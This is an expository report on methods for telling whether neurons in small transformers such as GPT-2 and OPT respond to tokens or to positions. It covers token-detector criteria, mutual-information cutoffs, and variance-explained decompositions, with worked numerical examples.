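# Measuring whether neurons in small transformers respond to tokens or positions

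## What it means for a neuron to respond to a token or a position

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, reads text as a sequence of small pieces called tokens and predicts the next token at each position. It makes these predictions using thousands of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number at every position. Researchers often label a neuron by what makes its number large, such as the word "the" or a position near the start of the text. These two labels are easy to confuse because many texts start with "the".

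Whether a neuron responds to a token or a position is easiest to determine in small transformers, from one-layer models up to about the size of GPT-2 small, a roughly 100-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Even in these models, a good answer depends on knowing what input the neuron receives.

### From text to a neuron's activation

A token is the unit that the model reads at one place: a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or, in models trained on artificial tasks, a digit or an abstract symbol. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which do not correspond one-to-one with words. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that a common word such as "on" often has four versions, with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space. Some of the neurons they examined respond differently to these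 versions. A token's position is its place counted from the start of the input.

The model first looks up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that it learned in training (768 of them in GPT-2 small). A token has the same embedding at every position. GPT-2 also has an embedding for each of its 1,024 positions, which it adds to the token's embedding. The sum is the hidden state at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the hidden state as a channel that every later part of the network reads from and adds its output to.

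Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward block (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. An attention head compares the current position with every position it can read, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of information from those positions. In the models covered here, a causal mask limits each head to the current position and earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately, and its hidden units are the neurons.

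The layer equations in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023), together with the neuron formula that Gurnee and colleagues give, yield the activation of a first-layer neuron at one place:

activation = σ( **w** · LN(**e** + **p** + **a**) + b )

Here **e** is the token embedding, **p** the position embedding and **a** the output of attention. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the list and divides by its standard deviation. The neuron's own parameters are a list of weights **w** and a single number b, the bias. The function σ is a nonlinearity: ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or in GPT-2 a smoother relative, GELU. If **w** has first had its own mean subtracted, the quantity inside σ splits up:

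(**w**·**e** + **w**·**p** + **w**·**a**) / s + b

where s is the standard deviation of the summed list. (Layer normalisation usually has learned scales and offsets too, but these fold into **w** and b.)

So every neuron in the first layer receives the token, the position and the context together, and none has a connection to the token alone. Calling a neuron a token detector means that **w**·**e** differs greatly between tokens while **w**·**p** hardly differs between positions. Anyone with the weights can compute both terms without running any text, but the neuron's response also depends on the bias, the nonlinearity and s.

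Suppose **w**·**e** is 4 for "the" and 0 for every other token, **w**·**p** is 2 at the first ten positions and 0 afterwards, attention contributes nothing and s is 1. With ReLU, the activation then depends on the bias like this:

| Bias | "the", early | "the", late | Other token, early | Other token, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

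With a bias of −3, the neuron fires only on "the", and three times as strongly near the start. With a bias of −5, it fires only on "the" near the start. The weights **w** are the same in all three rows. Context can affect the neuron even when **w**·**a** is zero. If the attention output doubles s, the 3 in the middle row becomes (4 + 2)/2 − 3 = 0, and the neuron no longer fires on an early "the".

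GELU turns −1 into about −0.16 rather than zero, so deciding whether a neuron fires requires a threshold, commonly an activation above zero. Beyond the first layer, the hidden state also contains the outputs of earlier attention heads and neurons, so the three-way sum no longer holds.

### Position without position embeddings

Many models have no position vector **p**. In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), for example, the input to the ReLU neurons is the sum of the hidden state and the attention output, without normalisation. Position enters only through attention, where rotary encoding makes a head's comparison of two positions depend on the distance between them.

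Neurons in such a model have access to absolute position, mainly because of the causal mask. A head at position t can attend only to the first t tokens, and its attention weights must sum to one whatever t is. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* gives a construction that uses only these two facts. In a model with no position encoding, a head spreads its attention evenly, copying a 1 from the marker that opens the text and a 0 from every other token. Its output at position t is exactly 1/t, and a neuron in the same layer can receive that number through **w**·**a**.

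The signal fades quickly, changing by 0.05 between positions 4 and 5 but by only about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) therefore treats it as weaker than the positional information available to a model with position embeddings.

Haviv, Ram and colleagues found in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) that trained models learn position in this way or a similar one. Their 125-million-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 22.15 without position embeddings and 22.04 with learned ones. In a large model that fills in blanks and has no causal mask, perplexity was 147 without position embeddings and about 4 with them. They also trained small classifiers, or probes, to guess a token's position from the hidden state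 of a 1.3-billion-parameter model without position embeddings. The guesses were no better than chance at the first layer, became informative within four layers, and were less precise for tokens further into the text. This model's first layer had therefore not learned to encode position, although the 1/t construction shows that a first layer could.

*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that probes can recover position from a causal transformer with random, frozen weights, and recover it better with more layers. A neuron's activation can therefore vary with position even when the network has learned nothing about position.

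Rotary models also carry information about absolute position. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much attention scores in three model families depend on absolute position after accounting for the distance between tokens. The effect was strongest in the first five positions and about a quarter as strong over the next seven. They traced it partly to the causal mask and partly to the hidden state, where the first token adds its own signal.

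In some recent designs, "position" may need to mean the distance between tokens rather than the count from the start. Kimi K3 alternates attention layers that have no position encoding with layers of another type that mix information from nearby positions. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, trained such hybrids at 120 and 350 million parameters and found that the local layers make neighbouring hidden states resemble each other, which gives later layers a measure of distance. Earlier probes had found no absolute position in hybrids, so neurons tuned to it may be the wrong thing to look for there.

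### Association, cause and use

If every input in a dataset starts with "The", "The" appears nowhere else, and a neuron fires only at the first position, we might make any of three different claims about what the neuron responds to.

The first is that the neuron's activation is associated with "The". The data show this, along with an equally perfect association with position 1.

The second is that "The" causes the activation. Testing this requires changing the input, by putting another token first or putting "The" seventh, and checking whether the neuron fires. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the token acts through **e** or **a**, because a new token changes both. It changes **a** because the attention head starts its comparisons from the current token and also reads from it.

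The third meaning is that the model uses the neuron to handle "The". Testing this requires changing the neuron and measuring the output, by setting the activation to zero and checking whether the predictions after "The" get worse.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, place such claims on a ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The bottom rung holds associations, the middle one the effects of interventions, and the top one counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on one particular input. Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one, and they complain that papers often report pure associations in causal language. Claims about cause and use both belong to the middle rung, but testing cause requires altering the input, while testing use requires altering the neuron. The two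 claims are separate because a token can drive a neuron whose output has no effect on the rest of the network.

A neuron can respond to a token without the model using that response. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested for such use by auditing descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much larger relative of GPT-2 small. One test gives the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and swaps in the activation that a supposed "years" neuron has on a different year. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. The paper found no evidence that the neurons played such a role, even though it tested top-scoring descriptions. The test could miss neurons that the model uses as a group, since Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons for a single token often have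 near duplicates, and changing only one of them may do little.

Researchers use the word "feature" in different senses, which obscures these differences. Some apply it to any direction in activation space, while others reserve it for something that has meaning to a person. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six levels of claims about a feature. At the lowest level, the hidden state only helps to predict some property of the input. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and at the sixth, the account predicts the results of experiments that were not used to build it. A feature claim about a neuron is best treated as having four parts: the neuron, the property of the input, the range of inputs, and whether the link is one of association, cause or use. For example, "Neuron 212 is a *the* neuron"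 specifies only the neuron and the property.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A neuron's association with a token is a matter of degree, and measuring it takes both sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of the token's occurrences at which the neuron fires. Specificity is the share of places without the token at which it does not fire. Neither is enough alone, because a neuron that fires everywhere has perfect sensitivity and one that never fires has perfect specificity.

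A neuron can have high specificity for a rare token and still fire mostly on other tokens. Suppose a token fills 1,000 places in a million, and a neuron has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The neuron fires at 900 of the token's 1,000 places and at 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 places. Only about 8% of its firings fall on the token. This percentage is usually called precision. A token detector must also have high precision, since it is supposed to fire almost only when its token is present.

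Papers define these terms differently, so their figures have to be converted to the definitions used here. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses "specificity" for what this report calls precision. It studies features that a second network extracted from the neurons of a one-layer transformer. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Those figures imply a specificity, as defined here, of at least 99.97%. Huang and colleagues report a "precision" of 0.64 and a "recall" of 0.50, but their precision is the share of matching strings that fire the neuron, which this report calls sensitivity, and their recall is what this report calls precision.

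Most labels start from the inputs that excite a neuron most, but those inputs don't measure its sensitivity. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts resembling the ones that activated a feature, then checked whether the feature fired again. Of 1,347 features that looked clearly interpretable, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These too were extracted features, not neurons, but a list of top examples omits sensitivity for both.

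Both definitions also apply to positions as long as the claim specifies a range, such as the first ten positions. They fit badly when an activation declines smoothly over hundreds of positions, because there is then no natural cutoff between on and off.

### Why small models, and what depends on the answer

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model with 512 neurons, few enough for a researcher to examine each one by hand. GPT-2 medium, which is no longer considered a large model, has 98,304. In a one-layer model, a neuron's effect on the output is also close to linear, which makes it easier to test how the model uses that neuron.

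Short inputs help even more. A model trained on sequences of five digits has only 100,000 possible inputs, and a laptop can run the model on all of them. Every token then occurs equally often at every position, and there is no sampling error. This is impractical for GPT-2, which has about 2.5 billion possible two-token inputs alone. Even placing each token once at each position, with a single choice of surrounding text, takes about 51 million runs. Claims about language models are therefore based on samples of text in which tokens and positions are already correlated.

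The labels matter because other work builds on them. Many interpretability researchers treat features as basic units and try to trace how weights connect them into circuits, the sub-networks that carry out a task. Any mistake in the labels carries over into the circuit. If a neuron that tracks position 1 is labeled a detector of "The", the circuit diagram will fit the data it was tested on but fail on a text where a title moves the opening "The" to a later position.

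## Finding token and position neurons from when they fire

The simplest record of a neuron's behaviour is a list of the places where it fires. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) uses such records to look for token detectors and positional neurons in OPT, a family of language models from Meta. The models it studies range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and only the smallest is close in size to GPT-2 small.

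OPT suits this approach because its neurons use ReLU, so there is no threshold to choose, and a neuron that is off outputs zero and adds nothing to the hidden state. The researchers could run all their main experiments on a single GPU because they recorded only neuron activations and loaded the large models one layer at a time. They used over 5 million tokens of text from Wikipedia, Reddit, Hacker News, mathematics problems and computer code.

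### The token-detector rule

Voita and colleagues call a neuron a token detector if it passes three steps:

1. Count how many different tokens it takes to account for at least 95% of the neuron's firings. Keep the neuron if five or fewer are enough.
2. List the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. Accept the neuron if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its firings.

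Step 2 sets a minimum sensitivity for each token, and step 3 sets a minimum precision for the whole list. (The counts leave out the token that opens each text, which causes most of the firings of many neurons.)

Suppose a neuron fires 10,000 times: 6,000 times on "title", 2,500 on "titles", 1,200 on "Title" and 300 on other tokens. The first three tokens account for 97% of the firings, so the neuron passes step 1. Now suppose the texts contain 6,100 instances of "title", 2,600 of "titles" and 2,000 of "Title". The neuron fires on 98%, 96% and 60% of them, respectively, so "Title" is excluded. The two remaining tokens cover only 85% of the firings, so the neuron fails. Someone who looked only at its firings would probably have called it a "title" neuron.

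The rule also allows few false firings. If a token appears at 1,000 places in a million, a neuron with 95% sensitivity fires at 950 of them. To pass, it can fire at no more than 50 of the other 999,000 places, a specificity of about 99.995%.

A neuron's list can contain more than five tokens because step 1 applies the limit only to the tokens needed to reach 95% of firings. Rare spellings can be on the list without counting towards the limit. One neuron in the 66-billion-parameter model has a list of eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself", and another has seven forms of "school".

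The largest model has 5,351 token detectors. No single layer detects more than about 1,500 different tokens, but the layers together detect over 10,000, because each one mostly covers tokens that the layers below do not. Voita and colleagues also compared the detectors' output weights with the model's vocabulary. For over 80% of the detectors, those weights lower the scores of the tokens that make the neuron fire. A detector for "title", for example, raises the score of "holder" as the next token and lowers the score of "title". They interpret this as the model removing information about the current token to make room for the next one. The weights show what the neuron adds, but not how much later layers depend on it.

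These findings apply less well to small models. Token detectors become more common as OPT models grow, and in the largest models a substantial share of neurons in the lower half of the layers respond to only one to five tokens. In models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the number of detectors rises over the early layers and then falls, while models with 13 billion or more already have many in the first layer.

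The 350-million-parameter model breaks the pattern with size. It has no dead neurons (neurons that never fire) and no sign that its neurons specialise in a few tokens. Voita and colleagues point out that this model applies layer normalisation after its attention and feed-forward blocks, while the others apply it before. A small transformer may therefore contain no token detectors at all, depending on its design.

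### Mutual information with position

Position needs a different measure, because a positional neuron may fire over hundreds of positions and no short list will describe it. Voita and colleagues use mutual information, which here means how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. Let T be the number of positions, fₜ the share of texts in which the neuron fires at position t, and f its firing frequency over all positions. Then

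I = (1/T) Σₜ [ fₜ ln(fₜ/f) + (1 − fₜ) ln((1 − fₜ)/(1 − f)) ]

Each term compares the neuron's behaviour at one position with its average behaviour. If the neuron fires equally often everywhere, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the total is 0. Suppose instead that a model has four positions and a neuron always fires at position 1 and never elsewhere, so f is 0.25. Position 1 contributes ln(1/0.25) = 1.386, and each other position contributes ln(1/0.75) = 0.288. The average of the four is 0.562.

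The factor 1/T gives all positions equal weight, which is correct here because the researchers used only texts that filled all 2,048 positions for this measurement. If the texts varied in length, early positions would occur more often than late ones, and each position would need to be weighted by its share of the data.

The paper treats a neuron as positional if its mutual information exceeds 0.05. The formula uses "log" without giving a base. The numbers here assume natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. If the base were 2, the cut-off would be about 0.035 nats and somewhat more neurons would pass.

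The formula doesn't take tokens into account, so a high score could come from a token that tends to occur at certain positions. To check for this, Voita and colleagues compared where neurons fire in Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code. If a neuron fires over the same range of positions in all three, a particular token is unlikely to be the cause.

### Position neurons in the smallest OPT models

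They sorted the passing neurons into four groups by how firing frequency changes with position. Oscillatory neurons fire over one range of positions, stop over the next, and then start again. Neurons in the second group always fire at some positions and never fire at others, but don't oscillate. Most of these always fire before a certain position and never after it, or the reverse. Neurons in the third group have a range where they always fire or a range where they never fire, but not both. For example, one might never fire in the first 500 positions and fire some of the time after that, depending on the text. The remaining neurons vary with position but have no range in which they always or never fire.

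Each pattern has a strong and a weak version. The three patterns with extremes are strong if the frequency reaches 0 or 1 and weak if it only comes close. For the remaining neurons, the label depends on how smoothly the frequency changes from one position to the next.

Small models have the clearest position neurons. The oscillatory pattern is the most common of the four in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models have no oscillatory neurons. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten strong ones. Their firing ranges have nearly the same shape but are shifted relative to each other, and all ten are needed to cover the 2,048 positions. Together they could narrow a position down to a fairly small set, but they cannot identify every position, since ten on/off neurons have at most 1,024 combined states. Other neurons that switch at a single point could narrow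 it further.

Voita and colleagues also trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with position embeddings and one without. They used 3 billion tokens of web text, compared with 180 billion for the original OPT models. The model without position embeddings still developed many strong positional neurons, which fits the finding by Haviv and colleagues that probes can recover position from such models. But it had no oscillatory neurons, and its positional neurons had simpler patterns, such as firing only after a certain position.

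One explanation is that such a model has to get position from the causal mask. A signal like 1/t can separate early positions from late ones, but it fades too quickly to drive a neuron that switches on and off repeatedly across 2,048 positions.

Training time could also explain part of the difference. In the model with position embeddings, strong positional patterns were present after 50,000 training batches, but oscillatory ones were still missing at 150,000 and appeared by 300,000. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues from theory and measured gradients that models without position encoding develop positional information more slowly. Longer training might have produced oscillatory neurons in the model without position embeddings too. A small model trained briefly may lack them for the same reason.

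Later work supports the main result. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same mutual-information procedure to GPT-2 models, which use GELU, and found position neurons, concentrated in the first three layers, with a similar variety of patterns. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five independently trained GPT-2 small models through three stages of training. Neurons that behaved alike across the models were also stable during training, particularly in the deeper layers. The evidence for stability is therefore weaker for position neurons, which are mostly in the early layers.

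OPT and GPT-2 both have learned position embeddings, so these results don't show how many neurons in a rotary model respond to absolute position. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that rotary encoding in Gemma-2 keeps absolute position out of the information attention heads copy.

### Testing the 0.05 cut-off

Mutual information can never exceed the neuron's own entropy, which is the uncertainty about whether it fires at a randomly chosen place:

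H = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

A neuron that fires half the time has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the highest possible value. A neuron that fires rarely has a much lower entropy, so its mutual information with position has a much lower maximum. If position alone decides whether the neuron fires, this mutual information equals the neuron's entropy, so the cut-off is easy to test by calculation.

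| Neuron | Positions | Mutual information (nats) | Above 0.05? | Share of own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only at position 1 | 2,048 | 0.0042 | No | 100% |
| Fires only at the first 5 positions | 2,048 | 0.0171 | No | 100% |
| Fires only at the first 17 positions | 2,048 | 0.0480 | No | 100% |
| Fires only at the first 18 positions | 2,048 | 0.0504 | Yes | 100% |
| Fires only in the first half | 2,048 | 0.6931 | Yes | 100% |
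| Never fires in the first quarter, then fires half the time | 2,048 | 0.1417 | Yes | 21% |
| Fires 66% of the time in the first half, 34% in the second | 2,048 | 0.0521 | Yes | 8% |
| Fires only at position 1 | 16 | 0.2338 | Yes | 100% |

With 2,048 positions, a neuron that fires at position 1 in every text and nowhere else depends entirely on position, yet it scores less than a tenth of the cut-off. A neuron that fires on exactly the first k positions passes only if k is at least 18, or at least 12 with base-2 logarithms. More generally, a neuron cannot pass if it fires at fewer than about 0.87% or more than about 99.13% of places, whatever it responds to.

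Voita and colleagues started looking for positional neurons after noticing some that fired only at the first few positions. But a neuron that fires only at the first five positions scores 0.017, so the cut-off excludes it. Their maps of positional neurons therefore probably leave out many that respond to the start of the text.

The cut-off also lets in neurons that depend only weakly on position. A neuron that fires 66% of the time in the first half of the text and 34% in the second passes, although knowing the position removes only 8% of the uncertainty about whether it fires. Voita and colleagues describe the neurons they select as depending on position rather than content. This description is fair for strong patterns, where the frequency is 0 or 1 over long ranges, but it greatly overstates the role of position in a neuron like this one, since the other 92% of the uncertainty must come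 from the tokens and their context.

Input length matters just as much. Models trained on artificial tasks often take short inputs, and with 16 positions, a neuron that fires only at position 1 scores 0.234 nats, well above the 0.05 cut-off. Even if it fired there in only 30% of texts, it would score 0.055 and still pass. A cut-off that is too strict for the start of a long text is therefore lax for a short one, so the 0.05 used for OPT is not a safe choice for a model with a different input length.

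Short inputs also make it easier for one neuron to pass both tests. If every 16-token input contains "The" only as its first token, a neuron that fires only on "The" meets the token-detector rule perfectly and also scores 0.234 nats for position.

### Dividing by the neuron's own entropy

A simple remedy is to divide the mutual information by the neuron's entropy. The result ranges from 0, when position gives no information about whether the neuron fires, to 1, when position fully determines whether it fires. A neuron that fires only at position 1 scores 1 whether there are 16 positions or 2,048.

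The reasoning behind the ratio comes from information theory. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) splits the information in a neuron's output into the part that comes from its inputs and the part that comes from randomness inside the neuron. When a transformer runs, the same input normally produces the same activation, so its neurons have no such randomness. Any information in the output that position doesn't explain must therefore come from the tokens, alone or in combination with position.

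The score depends on which entropy the mutual information is divided by. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) applies mutual information to real neurons, including hippocampal cells in a mouse running around a circular track. It uses the entropy of the stimulus as the maximum, which suits measuring how well hundreds of neurons together identify the stimulus. On that scale, a single on/off neuron could score at most about 9% for 2,048 equally common positions, because their entropy is 7.62 nats and one neuron can supply at most 0.693.

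The ratio helps most with neurons that respond to a combination of token and position. For example, a neuron might fire on "the" only in the first ten positions, in text where "the" makes up one token in twenty throughout. It fails the token-detector rule because nearly every "the" comes after the tenth position, where the neuron doesn't fire. Its score of 0.0013 nats also falls below the position cut-off. Dividing that score by the neuron's entropy gives 57%, which correctly indicates that its firing depends heavily on position but also on something else.

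The ratio is unreliable for neurons that hardly ever fire. If a neuron fires once in 5 million tokens of full-length text, its ratio is about 46%, even if it fired at that position by chance. Raw mutual information has the same upward bias, but its value for such a neuron is tiny and falls below the cut-off. Anyone who uses the ratio should therefore also require a minimum number of firings and report the raw value.

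A low ratio does not rule out a sharp positional limit either. The blog post *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* describes a neuron in GPT-2 small, number 1168, that responds when the current token has already appeared far enough back in the text. The post estimates from the weights that the neuron tends to fire only after about the first hundred positions. Suppose a neuron like this never fires in the first 100 of 1,024 positions and fires 5% of the time afterwards. Its mutual information with position is only 0.005 nats, and its ratio is under 3%. The low ratio is accurate as an average, because most of the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires lies in the other 924 positions, where firing depends on the text. But the ratio does not show that the neuron never fires near the start, which a plot of firing frequency against position would.

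### What an on/off record leaves out

Even with ReLU, an on/off record ignores how strongly a neuron fires. For example, a neuron's activation might fall steadily from 2 at the first position to 0.5 at the last, whatever the text. Because it is always above zero, its on/off record would carry no information about position. With a threshold of 1.25 instead of zero, the same neuron would be on for the first half of the positions and off for the second, which gives the maximum score of 0.693 nats.

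GELU poses another problem because its small negative outputs vary with the input. The output reaches a minimum of about −0.17 when the input is near −0.75, then returns towards zero as the input falls further. Researchers often put the threshold at zero anyway. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025), for instance, counts a GELU or SwiGLU neuron as activated if its output is above zero.

Counting a neuron as on only when its activation is above zero can hide its response to a token. Suppose the input to a GELU neuron is −0.75 whenever the token is "for" and −3 whenever it is "the". The outputs are −0.17 and −0.004, so the neuron reliably distinguishes the two tokens, but it counts as off for both.

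In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in Pythia 1.4B, a language model that uses GELU. They looked for pairs of places where a neuron received similar hidden states but responded very differently. For one neuron, "for" and "the" were such a pair. That neuron's input was negative for both members in eight of its ten most strongly separated pairs.

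They then tested whether models use these negative values. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they picked the roughly 1% of neurons in each layer whose inputs were distributed least like a bell curve, and set only the negative inputs to zero. Accuracy on grammar tests dropped sharply. It dropped much less when they did the same to a much larger group of ordinary neurons, chosen so that overall prediction worsened equally. The experiment shows that recording a negative activation as "off" can be wrong. It doesn't show how much an on/off record loses in a small transformer, because the models are far larger than GPT-2 small and the effect belongs to a select group of neurons.

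The same paper compared Pythia with OPT-1.3B and found less of this structure among OPT's negative inputs, as one would expect when ReLU discards them. So the on/off method was developed on the kind of model where it loses the least information, and Voita and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other activation functions. Gurnee and colleagues found similar position neurons in GPT-2, which confirms that the method can work with GELU, but we can't tell from their result how many neurons it missed.

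Gated neurons, used in newer designs, fit the on/off picture even less well. A gated neuron computes two numbers from the hidden state, passes one through a smooth function similar to ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that its activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If only activations above zero count as firing, the strongest negative responses are treated the same as no response.

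A neuron in the first layer of the protein model ESM-3 shows how an on/off record of firing can mislead. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) reports that the neuron's activation perfectly separates the token that opens each sequence from all other tokens. The activation is strongly negative on the opening token, moderately negative on the closing token, and positive on the ordinary amino acids in between. An on/off record would show the neuron firing on almost every token, with no difference between the opening and closing tokens, and the neuron would fail step 1 of the token-detector rule.

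## How much of a neuron's variance token and position explain

An on/off record counts an activation of 0.1 and an activation of 10 as the same event. Variance explained, or η², keeps the difference because it works with the activations themselves. It is the share of a neuron's variance that disappears once we know the token, or the position:

η² = 1 − (average variance within groups) / (total variance)

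The token's share of a neuron's variance is computed by grouping all the places in the data by token and averaging the variance of the activation within each group, with larger groups given more weight. Dividing this average by the total variance and subtracting the result from one gives the token's share. Grouping by position instead gives the position's share. The token's share is 100% if the activation is identical every time a given token occurs, and 0% if every token has the same average activation.

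This measure works in two cases where on/off records and the 0.05 cut-off failed. A neuron whose activation falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 over the text, regardless of the tokens, scores 100% for position even though it never switches off. A neuron that fires with equal strength at position 1 of every text, and nowhere else, also scores 100%, whether there are 16 positions or 2,048.

Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a constant leaves η² unchanged, so a neuron whose activation depends only on position scores 100% even if it varies only between 0.001 and 0.002. Reporting the variance alongside η² exposes such cases. Because variance depends on squares, one activation of 10 can also count as much as a hundred activations of 1. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 on a token that fills 0.1% of places, and 1 at another 5% of places, knowing whether the token is present explains about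 68% of the variance. Only 2% of the neuron's firings fall on that token, which is far too low a precision for a token detector, but a researcher who looked only at η² might call it one.

### Splitting an activation into parts

Separate shares for token and position don't show how the two combine. A two-way analysis of variance does, by writing each activation as a sum of five parts:

activation = mean + token effect + position effect + interaction + context remainder

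The mean is the neuron's average activation over all the data. A token's effect is the average activation on that token minus the mean, and a position's effect is the average activation at that position minus the mean. Adding the mean and the two effects gives a prediction for each pair of token and position. The interaction is the gap between this prediction and the pair's actual average. The context remainder is the variation in activation among occurrences of the same token at the same position, which must come from the surrounding text.

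The parts always sum to the activation, but their variances sum to the total variance only under certain conditions. Squaring the sum produces cross products, such as token effect times position effect. With balanced inputs, where every token occurs equally often at every position, the average of this product equals the average token effect times the average position effect. Both averages are zero, because each effect is a departure from the mean. The interaction averages zero for every token and at every position, and the context remainder averages zero within every pair, so the other cross products vanish as well. This leaves

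total variance = token + position + interaction + context

and dividing by the total gives four shares that add up to 100%. The tokens can differ from one another in frequency. It does no harm if "the" is a hundred times as common as "title", as long as neither is more common at some positions than at others.

The same split works for any number of factors. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) applies a three-factor version to language model activations. It calls the method functional ANOVA, traces it to a 1948 paper by Hoeffding, and leaves out the significance tests that usually come with analysis of variance.

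### A neuron that needs both

The smallest useful example has two tokens, A and B, and two positions. The four possible inputs are AA, AB, BA and BB, so each token occurs twice at each position. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for A at position 1 and 0 everywhere else.

| Place | Activation | Mean | Token effect | Position effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at position 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
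| A at position 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| B at position 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| B at position 2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Every entry in the last three columns is 0.25 or −0.25, so each of these parts has a variance of 0.0625. The total variance is 0.1875, so token, position and interaction each explain exactly one third of it, and context explains none.

The equal thirds come from having only two tokens and two positions. With ten of each, if a neuron fires for one token at one position, the token explains 9% of its variance, position explains 9%, and the interaction explains 82%. The interaction's share grows with the vocabulary, so small shares for token and position don't mean that neither matters. With two tokens and two positions, a neuron that fires for A at position 1 and for B at position 2 has a token share and a position share of zero. The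 interaction explains 100% of its variance, because its activation depends only on the combination of token and position.

For such neurons, the previous section's entropy ratio can differ greatly from the share of variance explained. Position scored 57% on that ratio for a neuron that fires on "the" only in the first ten of 2,048 positions, when "the" makes up one token in twenty throughout. For the same neuron, position explains 5% of the variance, the token 0.5%, and their interaction about 95%. The neuron fires 5% of the time in the first ten positions and never after them. Because firing is so rare overall, knowing the position removes much of the uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. But it does little to predict the activation, because the neuron is still silent 95% of the time in the first ten positions. Anyone reporting a "position share" should therefore specify which measure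 they used.

Interactions don't require any elaborate machinery in the network. In the first section's example, "the" added 4 to a neuron's input and an early position added 2, with no contribution from context. If the four combinations of token and position are equally common, the shares depend on the bias as follows (in rounded figures):

| Bias | Token | Position | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
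| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| −1 | 83% | 15% | 2% |
| −3 | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| −5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

In every row, the input to the ReLU is the sum of a token term and a position term. The interaction appears only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and it grows as the bias falls. A large interaction share may therefore come only from a high firing threshold.

The context remainder can also come from a simple, exact rule. Take the same four inputs and a neuron that outputs 1 at position 2 whenever the previous token is A. The current token explains none of the variance, position explains one third (because position 1 has no previous token), and the remaining two thirds counts as context. This happens because the analysis grouped places by the current token, while the neuron's rule depends on the previous one.

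### Hundreds of labels for GPT-2 neurons

Gurnee and colleagues used variance explained to sort neurons into families. They wrote several hundred automated tests, each based on a yes/no label for every token in the text. Some labels came from the vocabulary, such as whether a token is all capitals or contains a digit. Others came from spaCy, a software package that marks parts of speech and grammatical roles. For each neuron and each label they computed

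score = 1 − [ (1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1) ] / σ²(v)

Here v is the neuron's activation, y is 1 where the label applies and 0 where it doesn't, β is the fraction of places where it applies, and σ² is the variance. This is η² with two groups.

If a neuron is either on or off, and both its firings and the label are rare, the score is close to sensitivity times precision. The first section's neuron with 90% sensitivity and 8% precision scores about 7%, while one with 95% sensitivity and 95% precision scores about 90%. Real activations vary in strength, which lowers the score even when sensitivity and precision are perfect. For example, a neuron that fires on every occurrence of one rare token and on nothing else, with strength 1 on half of those occurrences and strength 3 on the other half, scores about 80%.

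Gurnee and colleagues tested only neurons that had close counterparts in other GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They found these neurons by comparing the models on 100 million tokens of text. The neurons made up about 1.3% of the total in GPT-2 medium and 4% in GPT-2 small. The families therefore describe a small minority of neurons, which the researchers had expected to be easier to interpret than the rest. Most of the published examples come from GPT-2 medium, which is larger than the small transformers covered here.

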